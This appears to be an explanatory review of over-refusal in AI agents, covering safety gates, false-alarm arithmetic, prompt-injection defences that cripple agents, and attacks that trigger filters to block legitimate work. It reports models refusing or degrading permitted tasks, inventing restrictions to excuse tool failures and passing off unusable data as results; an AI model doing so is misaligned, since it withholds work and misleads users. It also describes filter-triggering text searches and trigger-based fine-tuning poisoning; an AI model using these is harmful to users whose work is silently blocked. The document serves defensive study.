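# Over-refusal in AI agents: how safety checks can stop legitimate work

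## What safety checks on agents do when they stop work

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a task. It runs commands, edits files and sends messages, then reads the results and chooses its next step. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, calls a system more agentic the better it reaches complex goals in complex settings with little direct supervision. With little supervision, nobody may be watching when an agent goes wrong, so developers put checks between the agent and its actions. Here, a safety gate is any check that can stop or delay an agent's action.

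Safety checks prevent real damage, but they also stop legitimate work. Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a legitimate request that the agent could have carried out acceptably. It results from false positives, which are individual cases where a check marks a legitimate request or action as unsafe.

### One task, four gates

Suppose a company finds that an intruder has broken into one of its servers. It gives an agent access to the server and tells it to find out how the intruder got in, remove whatever the intruder left behind, replace the stolen passwords and bring the server back into service. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar agent, which has to detect an intrusion, analyze the malware and harden the system.

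The model itself is one of the safety checks. Developers train language models on example conversations and on ratings of their answers, and some of that material teaches the model to decline. The model may do so when the agent opens the intruder's program to see what it does. Campbell and colleagues, a team at the company Scale AI, distinguish a flat denial, a denial accompanied by explanation or deflection, and "degraded assistance", which is generic guidance with the usable detail left out. Degraded assistance is a particular problem for an agent because it doesn't produce an error. The agent receives a vague paragraph about securing servers and may carry on as though that were a result.

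The study used 2,390 legitimate requests from student teams defending live systems in a national competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting degraded answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none about log analysis. Newer models will have different rates, but on those figures the agent would be more likely to stall at the malware than at the server's logs. A refusal in words also doesn't always stop the action. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), models that declined unsafe requests in chat sometimes still made the tool call.

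If the model does propose an action, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, next checks it against fixed rules, according to Anthropic's documentation. These rules, written by the user or an administrator, can allow a command, deny it or make the agent ask the user first. A deny rule blocks the command in every mode. Rules match the command as written, regardless of its purpose, so a rule that forbids a certain kind of deletion protects an intruder's files as well as the company's. Shavit and colleagues also describe time limits, under which an agent halts until a person reauthorizes it.

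Many actions pass at this stage because they use tools on Anthropic's fixed list of those that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches. Most of the rest go to a classifier, a second model that reviews each proposed action before it runs. By default, the classifier blocks several actions that an incident responder may need to take, including writing to a secret manager (the store where the new passwords would go), changing DNS records, and draining cluster nodes. It also blocks irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session began, which include the intruder's files.

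An agent can often recover from a block of this kind. Claude Code gives the agent the reason, usually by naming the rule, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the result as a redirection in which the agent tries another way. If the classifier blocks a recursive delete because the command doesn't show which directory a variable refers to, the agent can rerun the command with the full path written out. The user can also clear many blocks by naming the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. That approval normally covers only one action.

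Classifiers that screen a model's traffic can lead to a refusal, a switch to another model, or a delay. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a response that ends with a marked refusal, a category and an explanation. The developer can then retry on a fallback model, a less capable or more restricted model that answers in place of the main one. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warned developers that the company's automated systems might mistake their security work for misuse and reroute it to GPT-5.2. For some later models, OpenAI holds a request for extra checks without refusing it, shows a notice that the checks take time, and offers a faster model that may handle complex work less well.

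The last check is escalation, in which the work waits while a human or a higher check makes the decision. Claude Code pauses automatic approval and asks the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent runs unattended and has no way to ask, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with whatever other work it can do. Shavit and colleagues worry that a user who must approve many decisions has little time for each, so approval can become what they call a "rubber stamp."

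### What does not count as over-refusal

Some refusals are right. Anthropic blocks certain security requests by default, and *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gives ransomware development and mass data exfiltration as examples, on the ground that they have little or no legitimate defensive use. Few people will dispute this for ransomware, but mass exfiltration is a harder case. Before anyone wipes a compromised server, an investigator may well want to copy its full disk, including customer records, to another machine. Like data theft by an intruder, this is a bulk transfer of sensitive data out of a recently hacked server, so a safety check could block it.

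Blocking a command is an over-refusal if the destination is the company's own evidence store and the person asking has the authority to ask, but it protects the company if the instruction came from text that an intruder planted. The command could be identical in both cases. A safety check that can't tell which case it is in can reasonably block a legitimate request, and the block still counts as a false positive because the request was legitimate. Claude Code lets administrators list trusted destinations in advance, which supplies the missing information for the destinations they thought to include.

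A model may also refuse because it is unable to do the task. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals in public training data into sixteen categories under two headings. "Should not" covers reasons such as law and privacy. "Cannot" covers missing skills, missing information, requests that make no sense, and tools or media the model lacks. The researchers found that refusals can't be cleanly divided this way, because anyone can construct a request that falls under both headings. For example, a user could ask for a graphic image from a model that may not produce such content and cannot produce images at all.

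In the server example, suppose someone asks the agent to run the intruder's program and record what it does. The agent has no isolated machine to run it on, and it replies that running malware would be unsafe. One way to tell whether this is over-refusal is to ask whether the agent could have done the work acceptably without the safety objection. Here it could not, because it would have had to run malware on a live server, so the refusal falls outside the definition. The wording of a reply is weak evidence of over-refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which distinguishes refusals that cite a provider's policy from those that cite ethics, notes that what models claim to be doing often differs from what they do.

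Agents sometimes cite a restriction when the real problem is a tool failure. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four models thirty routine office requests and twelve mock tools, all set to report success while returning empty or unusable data. The setup contained no privacy rule. Under neutral instructions, one answer in 396 (0.25%) invented a restriction to explain the missing data. Singh then added a standing instruction to prioritize privacy and data security and not to share restricted information. The rate rose to 15 in 380 (3.95%), and nine of those 15 answers involved medical records. When asked for a patient's allergy history, one model cited privacy and security protocols, although the record had come back without usable data.

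These were GPT-4o and Llama 3 models and the counts are small, so the rates may not apply to current agents. Still, a hospital that loosened its privacy rules in response to that answer would fix nothing, because the fault was in the database connection. Invented restrictions were far from the most common failure. Under the neutral instructions, 56.6% of answers presented the unusable data as a genuine finding.

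Users could also easily mistake a product's message about a failed check for a judgment about the action. Anthropic lists one such message under server errors: "Auto mode could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety." Another Anthropic message for the same kind of fault explains that a model is temporarily unavailable, so auto mode cannot determine whether the action is safe.

### When a gate gives no answer

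The designer of any gate has to choose whether it fails closed or fails open. A gate that fails closed stops the agent when a check fires, fails or gets no answer, while one that fails open lets the agent continue. OpenAI tells developers of security agents to deny unauthorized actions, pause ambiguous ones for human approval, and fail closed when review is unavailable.

When a safety check fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks actions but lets helper agents' reports through. If Anthropic's server is supposed to review an action and returns no verdict, for instance because the check timed out, Claude Code denies the action, and after ten such responses in a row it can stop the agent's turn. If a helper finishes its part of the job while the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. A plausible reason for the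 difference is that ignoring a harmful action, such as a deletion, doesn't reverse it, while the main agent can still disregard a bad report, and the helper's individual actions have already gone through the safety checks.

Failing closed is cautious when the agent is making a single deletion, but less clearly so when it is halfway through a cleanup. Suppose an agent cleaning up a server after a break-in has switched off the monitoring to reinstall it, and the classifier stops responding. Claude Code then denies each further command that needs review. The monitoring stays off and the intruder's way in stays open, which leaves the server worse off than if the agent had finished the job or never started it.

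Computer security conventionally protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Availability means that legitimate users can use a system when they need it, and an attack on it is called a denial of service. Campbell and colleagues apply the term to refusals, writing of "safety-induced denial-of-service." They argue that the burden falls on defenders, because an attacker can choose a model without safety training, while a defender inside an organization will usually rely on a model that has it. If outsiders can trigger a safety check at will, they can also use it to stop the agent.

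### Why most alarms are false

A fairly accurate safety check can still be wrong nearly every time it flags an action if harmful actions are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 agent actions is harmful, and that a check catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Over 1,000,000 actions, it would flag 95 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its flags would be wrong.

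| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All actions | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The gate raises 10,094 alarms, of which 95 (0.94%) are for harmful actions. Catching all 100 harmful actions would raise that share only to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be correct, with detection still at 95%, the designer would have to cut the share of harmless actions flagged from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

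Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for software that monitors computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the detected event is. He assumed a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Even if the detector misses nothing, about two thirds of its alarms are genuine at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and only about 2% are genuine at 1 in 1,000. Based on studies of plant operators, he thought most people would lose faith in an alarm well before the genuine share fell that low, though he knew of no experiments on security staff.

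False alarms are in one respect worse for agents, because a guard can ignore one, but a check that wrongly blocks an action has already stopped the work. Errors also add up over a task. If each reviewed action had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, a task with 100 such actions would finish without a wrong block only about 37% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because they cluster in certain kinds of work, as the figures for hardening and log analysis suggest. Some users may therefore be blocked much more often than others.

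The gate can still be worth using. It makes about 105 wrong blocks for every harmful action it catches, so it prevents more harm than it causes if the average harmful action does more than 105 times as much harm as the average wrong block. A wrong block might delay a developer by one minute, while a missed action could destroy a production database and do more harm than thousands of wrong blocks combined. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a similar tradeoff for security alarms, where acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

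The trade-off depends on two conditions that the arithmetic leaves out. First, people have to keep the gate switched on. Lecture notes from the University of Texas at Austin's *Intrusion Detection* warn that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore it, in which case the 95 catches are lost too. Second, a wrong block has to do little harm. That is often true for a developer, but on a server with an intruder still inside, the wrong block may itself cause serious damage.

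### Error, attack and incentive

Legitimate work stops for one of three reasons: a safety check blocks it by mistake, someone triggers the check on purpose, or incentives favor stopping over continuing.

Earlier refusals in an agent's context can make it more likely to refuse legitimate work. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), the model Llama-3.1-8B refused none of a set of ordinary agent tasks at the start, but refused 14.8% of them after researchers placed twenty examples of refusal in its context. The effect varied widely between models, and Qwen3-30B-A3B reached a refusal rate of only 0.8%.

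Prompt injection changes what an agent does by planting text in material the agent reads. An attacker can use it to make the agent stop, without access to the gate itself. For example, the intruder on the compromised server can write to the logs that the agent must examine. Claude Code withholds the contents of files and web pages from the classifier requests it sends, so hostile text in them cannot reach the classifier directly. A separate probe scans incoming material for suspicious content, and in principle planted text could still set it off. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary traffic gives little idea of this risk, because it doesn't cover text written by an attacker.

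Incentives can lead an agent to stop legitimate work even when every gate works as its designers intended and no one is attacking the agent. If a failed attempt lowers an agent's score more than a refusal does, the agent scores best by stopping whenever success looks doubtful. "Strategic paralysis" has no settled technical definition, but here it means a state in which an agent does little useful work because stopping is its best response to its gates or its scoring. The agent doesn't have to plot to reach this state, since training that rewards stopping is enough. An agent that keeps trying but keeps getting stopped by a faulty classifier is blocked rather than paralyzed in this sense.

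## Agents trained to resist prompt injection that stopped working

Some training meant to protect agents from prompt injection has left them unable to do ordinary work. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave 97 harmless tasks to two small models and to versions of such models with defensive training. One trained version finished only one task. These results support the claim that some training recipes seriously damage small agents, but not Li and Zhao's broader conclusion that such training systematically destroys an agent's competence. Later work suggests that a better recipe reduces competence only slightly.

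### The agent loop

At each step, an agent's model receives a description of its tools, the user's task and a record of the steps so far, then writes an action. A surrounding program runs the tool and adds the output to the record. In this experiment, each run ended when the model issued a "finish" action or reached ten steps.

In a chat, the user sees a refusal and can rephrase the request, but in an agent loop, the surrounding program treats a refusal or an unreadable action as a recoverable error and prompts the model to try something else. In a cascade failure, one refusal or invalid step leads to repeated retries until the agent reaches its step limit. In one of Li and Zhao's examples, an agent had to check a bank balance and transfer $500 if the account held more than $1,000. It checked the balance correctly, then declined to make the transfer nine times in a row.

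The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a bank and a travel agency, and includes tasks such as paying a bill described in a file. The benchmark's own scoring is strict, because a program checks both the agent's answer and the final state of the simulated accounts. AgentDojo also has 629 security tests that pair a user's task with an attacker's goal.

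Li and Zhao left out those attacks and instead added attack-like phrases from a pool of 50 to tool outputs, at a rate of 0.3, to test whether suspicious wording in harmless text would stop the agent. The model takes its first step before it receives any tool output, so the phrases cannot have caused a failure at that step.

### Three training methods, one of them altered

All three defenses try to teach a model to follow its user and ignore instructions in outside data. StruQ puts instructions and data in separately marked parts of the prompt and trains the model to obey only the instructions in the first part. *SecAlign* (2024) trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) revises that method.

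In an example training pair from Chen and colleagues, a user asks for a recipe. The data specifies an omelette, followed by a planted question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is the omelette recipe and the rejected answer is about yoga, so the pair does not reward refusal.

Li and Zhao describe different training data for their SecAlign models. In their example, the user asks for a file's contents, and the file includes a planted order to delete everything. In the preferred answer, the model says that it can't execute instructions from file contents and that the file looks adversarial, but it never gives the user the contents, so the training rewarded over-refusal. The 30,000 training pairs also covered office work, banking and travel, three of AgentDojo's four settings. These models' refusals of AgentDojo tasks are therefore less surprising, and may reflect this training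 set more than SecAlign as published.

### What broke

| Base model | Defensive training | Valid first step | First step refused | First step unusable | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 14.4% |
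| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 5.2% | 71.1% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0.0% | 99.0% |

The abstract compares timeouts on 99% of tasks with 13% for the baselines, but these figures come from different base models. The 99% is for Mistral-7B trained with SecAlign, and Mistral-7B already ran out of steps on 49.5% of tasks without any defensive training. The losses are still large, since SecAlign doubled Mistral's timeouts from 48 tasks to 96 and raised Llama-3-8B's from 13 to 35.

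The first-step failures are the clearest evidence of damage. SecAlign models refused almost half of the tasks before reading any outside content. StruQ models mostly produced actions that the surrounding program couldn't use. Li and Zhao considered whether StruQ's special tags were simply preventing the program from reading the actions. They stripped the tags before reading each action, inspected the failures by hand, and found that most had other causes.

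Li and Zhao's explanation for the timeouts, that a bad first step repeats on every retry, fits the table poorly. On both base models, StruQ caused more bad first steps than SecAlign but fewer timeouts. SecAlign on Mistral began 52 tasks with a valid action and finished one, so at least 51 tasks went wrong later, after tool outputs had started to arrive. The planted phrases may have caused these failures, but Li and Zhao report no matching run without the phrases, and Mistral was a weak agent to begin with.

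The "cascade failure rate" also counts every task that ran out of steps, whether or not the model refused. Some AgentDojo tasks need up to 18 tool calls, and an agent that makes one call per step can't make that many within the ten-step limit, so part of the rate reflects the limit.

### Finished or correct?

One appendix to Li and Zhao's paper defines a completed task as one the agent finishes with the correct result, but according to another, the program registers completion even when the result is wrong. The reported figures seem to fit the second description, because the completion rate and cascade failure rate add up to 100% for every model. Under the first, tasks finished with a wrong result would count in neither rate, and the total would be lower.

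The scores would also be implausibly high if "completed" meant that the agent had solved the task. Without defensive training, Llama-3-8B "completed" 86.6% of the tasks. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, Debenedetti and colleagues found that the much larger Llama 3 70B solved 34.5%, and Chen and colleagues later measured 80.4% for GPT-5. The word almost certainly means only that the agent declared itself finished.

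StruQ on Llama-3-8B took a valid first step on only 22 of the 97 tasks, yet it completed 78, meaning that it ended them with a "finish" action. It therefore completed at least 56 of the 75 tasks that began with an invalid step, which conflicts with the claim that retries fail because the incompetence is systematic. However, completing a task may not mean that the agent did what was asked. Forty tasks ended within two steps, and at least 18 of those began with an invalid step. If "finish" counts as a step, as it does in the paper's worked example, the agent ended those 18 tasks without receiving any tool output, and it is hard to see how it could have paid a bill or found an appointment that way.

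The completion figures could therefore understate the damage as well as overstate it. A model that stops early with a wrong answer scores better than one that keeps trying until the limit. The reported average task lengths for six of the seven models are also impossible given the paper's own breakdown of when tasks ended. Llama-3-8B's average can be at most 4.8 steps on that breakdown, but the paper gives 5.32. The size of each loss is uncertain, although these problems are unlikely to account for a near-total failure like SecAlign on Mistral.

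### Harmless documents that looked dangerous

Li and Zhao also built a set of 350 prompts to test whether the models reacted to words or to actual threats. Of these, 289 were attacks and 61 were harmless technical texts with words such as "override" and "bypass". Llama-3-8B refused 43 of the 61 harmless texts (70.5%) when trained with StruQ and 15 (24.6%) when trained with SecAlign. Mistral refused 54.5% with StruQ and 36.1% with SecAlign. Without either kind of training, both models refused none.

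The gap partly results from how Li and Zhao chose the prompts. They started with 1,000 and defined the harmless group as those that an undefended model completed and a defended one refused. This selection largely guaranteed the zero for the undefended models, and it means that 70.5% is not an estimate of how often StruQ would refuse ordinary documents. Li and Zhao say the set is for finding kinds of failure, not for estimating overall performance.

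The same selection undermines their claim that defensive training reduced security. Llama-3-8B refused 82.7% of the attacks without defensive training, 37.4% after StruQ and 26.7% after SecAlign. But 160 of the 289 attack prompts were included because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had complied. Many of the attacks also came from a malicious user rather than from text planted in outside data, and Chen and colleagues exclude malicious users from the threats Meta SecAlign is meant to stop.

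The paper's results list a false refusal rate of 0.2% for Meta SecAlign, apparently on the same 61 prompts, but even one refusal out of 61 would be 1.6%. An appendix gives the same 0.2% for a different set of 500 harmless prompts, of which Meta SecAlign refused one and the untrained Llama-3.1-8B refused three. Meta SecAlign may well refuse less than the other two, but this comparison can't show that.

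### When words stand in for threats

Li and Zhao attribute all these failures to shortcut learning. A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training examples but isn't the reason for that answer. If most training texts containing "ignore" or "override" are attacks, a model can do well in training by reacting to those words. It will then stop at harmless manuals that contain the words, and an attacker who avoids the words may get through.

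The results on the harmless documents fit this explanation fairly well. StruQ on Llama-3-8B refused about 70% of them, whether or not the subject was security. SecAlign refused 1 of the 30 texts on general technical topics but 14 of the 31 on security, so it seems to have learned a narrower association between those words and a security setting.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined how such associations form in chat models. Its example is a request for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. The deception is harmful, but the request also contains a polite appeal for help, a video and a product endorsement. Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can learn to associate the harmless parts with refusing too. Xue and colleagues call these parts refusal triggers.

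To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from the training requests and keep the rest. Before training, a version of Llama 3 that seldom refused anything refused 3.6% of these cleaned requests. After training only on harmful requests and refusals, it refused all the cleaned requests. When harmless examples received four fifths of the training weight, it still refused 71% of the cleaned requests, but only 45% of looser rewordings that dropped some of the original details. In a Llama 2 model's internal representations, after similar training, the harmless questions it refused were also closer to the cleaned requests than the ones it answered were.

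The remedy is to add harmless examples to the safety training that closely resemble the harmful ones. The standard approach adds general harmless examples, which rarely resemble them, so the model can tell the two apart without learning what makes a request harmful. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general examples with 248 matched ones made from the cleaned requests. Their Llama 3 model refused 95.8% of grade-school math problems when trained with the general examples and 1.0% when trained with the matched ones. On a set of hard harmless prompts, it refused 99.9% with the general examples and 59.2% with the matched ones, compared with 16.8% before any safety training.

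The matched examples left the model somewhat easier to misuse than the general examples did. It complied with 8.0% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 1.4% for the model given general examples and 85.7% for the original model. The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as apologies, so the figures don't account for vague or degraded answers. They also didn't test agents. Still, a few hundred well-chosen examples did far more to prevent over-refusal than a much larger general collection, so trying the remedy requires little data.

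Models can also learn to use an instruction's position as a shortcut for spotting attacks. Chen and colleagues found that SecAlign training cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that Llama-3.3-70B solved from 59.8% to 6.2%. This supports Li and Zhao's basic finding on a model almost nine times as large, using AgentDojo's own test of success. SecAlign always placed its practice attacks at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the system's general instructions come first and the user's request comes last. A model with this shortcut returned an empty reply when a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment.

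Chen and colleagues moved about half of the practice attacks to the beginning of the data. They also took the training answers from the model itself instead of an older model, so that training would not push it toward another model's style. The model solved 84.5% of the tasks with both changes, compared with 15.5% with only one.

Suspicious words are a weaker explanation for Li and Zhao's first-step failures, because the agents had not yet seen the planted phrases. SecAlign's early refusals could come from training data that rewarded refusing. StruQ's malformed actions might mean that further training damaged the model's ability to write a valid command. Li and Zhao classify both failures as shortcut learning, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

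### How a small error rate ends long tasks

Longer tasks are more likely to be ended by a false stop. If each step has an independent probability *p* of a false stop, and any stop ends the task, a task with *n* steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.5%, a 50-step task fails about 22% of the time (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). Keeping that failure rate below 1% would require at most about one false stop in 5,000 steps.

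Li and Zhao note that earlier defenses reported false-positive rates below 5% in single-exchange tests. A 5% rate may be tolerable for a chatbot, where a user can ask again, but under the same assumptions it would end 40% of ten-step tasks.

Retries reduce the loss if their failures are independent of the first attempt's. With *p* at 0.5% and one retry per step, both attempts fail only 0.0025% of the time, and the loss over 50 steps drops from 22% to about 0.1%. If the retry fails whenever the first attempt did, the loss stays at 22%. The most useful measurement is therefore how often an agent succeeds on its next attempt after a false stop, which requires a test with more than one exchange.

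Li and Zhao's setup may have made repeated failures more likely. Their models always chose the most probable next word, which removes the random variation that might let a retry succeed. The program changed the prompt after each failure, but the earlier refusals stayed in the record. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap* found that past refusals can make some models refuse more. A rule like Claude Code's limit of three blocks in a row, applied to refusals, would have brought a person into the bank transfer at step four, with six steps left.

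### Does the cost persist in stronger agents?

Li and Zhao tested models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small and old by 2026 standards. They expect the same mechanism in larger models, though not necessarily the same numbers. Their results include an exception, Meta SecAlign, which completed 85.6% of the tasks, one percentage point below the baseline.

That baseline is slightly wrong because it is for Llama-3-8B, while Meta SecAlign builds on Llama-3.1-8B. In a second run, Li and Zhao marked all tool outputs as untrusted, as the method intends, and completion rose to 89.7%. They count this as evidence against the defense because the model never refused or warned about the planted phrases. But the method trains the model to ignore planted text and carry on with the user's task, so completing the task without a refusal or warning is the intended behavior.

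They also object that developers would have to know which content is hostile before marking it. Chen and colleagues only require the developer to know which content came from outside, which is usually clear for a web page or an email. The objection is stronger when a user pastes outside text directly into a request.

Better evidence comes from tests of the same model before and after Meta SecAlign training, scored by AgentDojo's own checks.

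| Model | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Attacks successful before | Attacks successful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3% | 42.3% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 56.7% | 54.6% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7% | 87.6% | 26.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8% | 84.5% | 14.7% | 1.9% |

Three of the models lost one or two percentage points. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the large gain for Llama-3.3-70B is a general benefit. Before the training, that model often failed to issue a usable tool call or kept restarting its calls, so agents can evidently get stuck in loops without any defensive training. The training happened to fix both problems, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

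The developers ran these tests on their own method, using attacks fixed in advance. On another benchmark, an attack that searches for wording that works on the particular model succeeded against the trained Llama-3.3-70B in 47.1% of cases, compared with 98.1% for the untrained version. The training therefore gives only partial protection, though it causes little loss of work.

Among commercial models, Gemini 3 Pro solved 92.8% of AgentDojo tasks in the same study, while attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time. Without an undefended version for comparison, nobody outside Google can tell how much its defenses reduce its usefulness, but an agent can clearly be both useful and fairly resistant. Developers continue to train models to be both. *IH-Challenge* (2026) trained a version of GPT-5-Mini to resolve conflicts between instructions of different rank, and the trained model resisted prompt injection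 better than the original. After this training, most of the extra defenses built around the model no longer helped, and some made it less robust.

AgentDojo may still understate how much legitimate work these defenses block. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan based on what it finds, and that the tool outputs contain few helpful instructions. A defense can therefore score well by making the agent ignore every instruction in those outputs. Real websites contain many instructions that an agent has to follow, such as a message at checkout telling the customer to log in first.

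Their benchmark has 60 tasks with an average of 7.1 steps, and each contains at least one such helpful instruction. They compared nine defenses on GPT-4o and found none acceptable for deployment. Some let too many attacks through, while most of the others stopped too much legitimate work. Filters that scan tool outputs for injected instructions mistook helpful instructions for injected ones, and the share of completed tasks fell almost to zero. Defenses that fix a plan in advance failed when the agent discovered halfway through that it needed another tool.

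Meta SecAlign's training carries a similar risk, because every instruction in outside text in its training data is an attack that the model should ignore. A login prompt is also an instruction in outside text, but whether the agent should follow it depends on who put it there and whether it serves the user's task. The model can't learn to make that distinction from this data.

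## Attacks that make safety filters block legitimate work

Training mistakes can stop an agent, and so can an outsider who deliberately gets a filter to reject the text the agent is working with. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025), which first appeared in October 2024, gave an early account of this attack. The attack exploits a filter's false positives, whereas most earlier research on attacking filters had dealt with jailbreaks, which exploit false negatives to get harmful requests through.

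### A few words that block every request

In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker has to get text into the victim's requests. Many programs that use language models wrap whatever the user types in a prompt template, which is fixed text stored in a configuration file. An attacker could alter that file through a flaw in the program, or trick the user into installing an altered template. They point to AnythingLLM, a framework for building such programs, for which a public database listed 46 vulnerabilities, most of them involving unauthorized file access. Someone with that access could also crash the program, but the user would notice at once, whereas a safety refusal looks routine.

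To find the text, the researchers started with an openly harmful request. Adding it to harmless prompts already made the filter reject most of them. A program then repeatedly swapped or deleted fragments of the request. It kept versions that still triggered the filter on a set of harmless test prompts, and favored short ones whose meaning differed from the original. After about 50 rounds, only a few words of nonsense remained.

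The search therefore mainly made the text harder to notice, since the original request could already get most prompts blocked. On Llama Guard 3, a standard search method without these preferences produced text averaging 179 characters, compared with 40 for the search that used them. Even when the researchers allowed only English words, their published examples kept words for violent crimes, which anyone who opened the template would probably notice. When they also banned a list of toxic words, the average length rose to 49 characters, and Llama Guard 3 still rejected 97.6% of the harmless prompts.

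Llama Guard is a family of Meta models that label a conversation safe or unsafe. The other models in the table are chat models, which block prompts by refusing them, as they were trained to do. Each figure is the share of harmless prompts that the model blocked.

| Safeguard | Attacker can inspect the model, text at the end | Attacker can inspect the model, text at a random place | Attacker can only send queries, text at the end |
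|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | 53.5% | not reported |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | 79.6% | not reported |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 83.5% | 85.1% |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 99.9% | 94.3% | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 | not applicable | not applicable | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | not applicable | not applicable | 15.5% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted the attack because it reasons about the request. But GPT-4o is not one of OpenAI's dedicated reasoning models, and no experiment isolated the effect of reasoning. The attacker also needs to know roughly which filter the victim uses. Text tuned on Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2 to block 65.8% of prompts, but caused GPT-4o to block only 0.7%.

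The attack worked best on short prompts. The test prompts were 100 to 3,000 characters long, but an agent's working record can be far longer. The blocking rate would probably fall if the filter read the whole record at once, and fall less if it checked each message or file separately.

This kind of block lasts until someone cleans the template. The researchers didn't measure how long that takes, but they advise users who see many failed requests to manually check the whole path from template to model.

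In tests, two automatic defenses lowered the attack's success rate, at best to around 40%. One randomly changes parts of each request, which may stop the attacker's finely tuned text from working. The other adds a protective text tuned to counteract the attack. Both also made the filter much less accurate in ordinary use. With no attack under way, it caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

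### Poisoned safeguards

An attacker without access to the user's computer might still be able to tamper with the model's training data. Companies often fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, and some use outside services or downloaded data sets to do it. Zhang and colleagues added examples to the fine-tuning data in which a harmless request receives a refusal. Ten such examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 refuse 57.4% of harmless requests, while GPT-4o refused 2.3%.

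A variant teaches the model to refuse only when a request contains a trigger sentence. Each harmless request appears twice in the training data, once with a normal answer and once with the trigger sentence and a refusal. With 20 examples, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of harmless requests that contained the trigger, and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. The paper's introduction says that 20 examples can make ChatGPT deny 78% of user prompts, but that figure applies only to GPT-3.5 when the trigger is present.

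The variant requires more access, because the attacker must both poison the model's training and get the trigger into the victim's requests. But the trigger can be an ordinary polite instruction that no reviewer would question. Removing the trigger from a user's prompt template would unblock that user, but the model would still refuse other requests containing it until somebody retrained or replaced the model. A routine test for over-refusal would probably miss this behavior unless the test prompts contained the trigger.

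### When detection does the attacker's work

An attacker can use prompt injection without access to the user's machine or the model. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, includes injections meant only to deny service. The researchers also measure an agent's resistance to denial of service by how much of the user's work it still completes under any attack. When they planted a message telling the agent to carry out the attacker's task before the user's, the share of user tasks solved fell by 10 to 25 percentage points for most models.

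Safety gates caused only part of that loss, if any. Some agents obeyed the attacker, and others lost information they needed. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an AgentDojo example in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injection has replaced the details needed to pay it.

That study also compared defenses on GPT-4o under attack. The model solved 60.9% of tasks with no defense, 32.0% with a detector that looks for injections, and 68.0% with a sanitizer that tries to clean the text. Debenedetti and colleagues had found that adding a detector cut successful hijacks to 8%, so a detector can protect the user's account and still nearly halve the number of tasks the agent completes.

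An attacker can hijack an agent by planting an instruction that the safety filter misses and the agent obeys. If the filter stops the agent whenever it detects such an instruction, the attacker can also block the agent's work by planting one that the filter catches. Both attacks fail only if the agent ignores the instruction and continues its task. When the attacker just wants the agent to stop, a more accurate filter makes the attack more reliable, and the crudest injection works best because every filter recognizes it.

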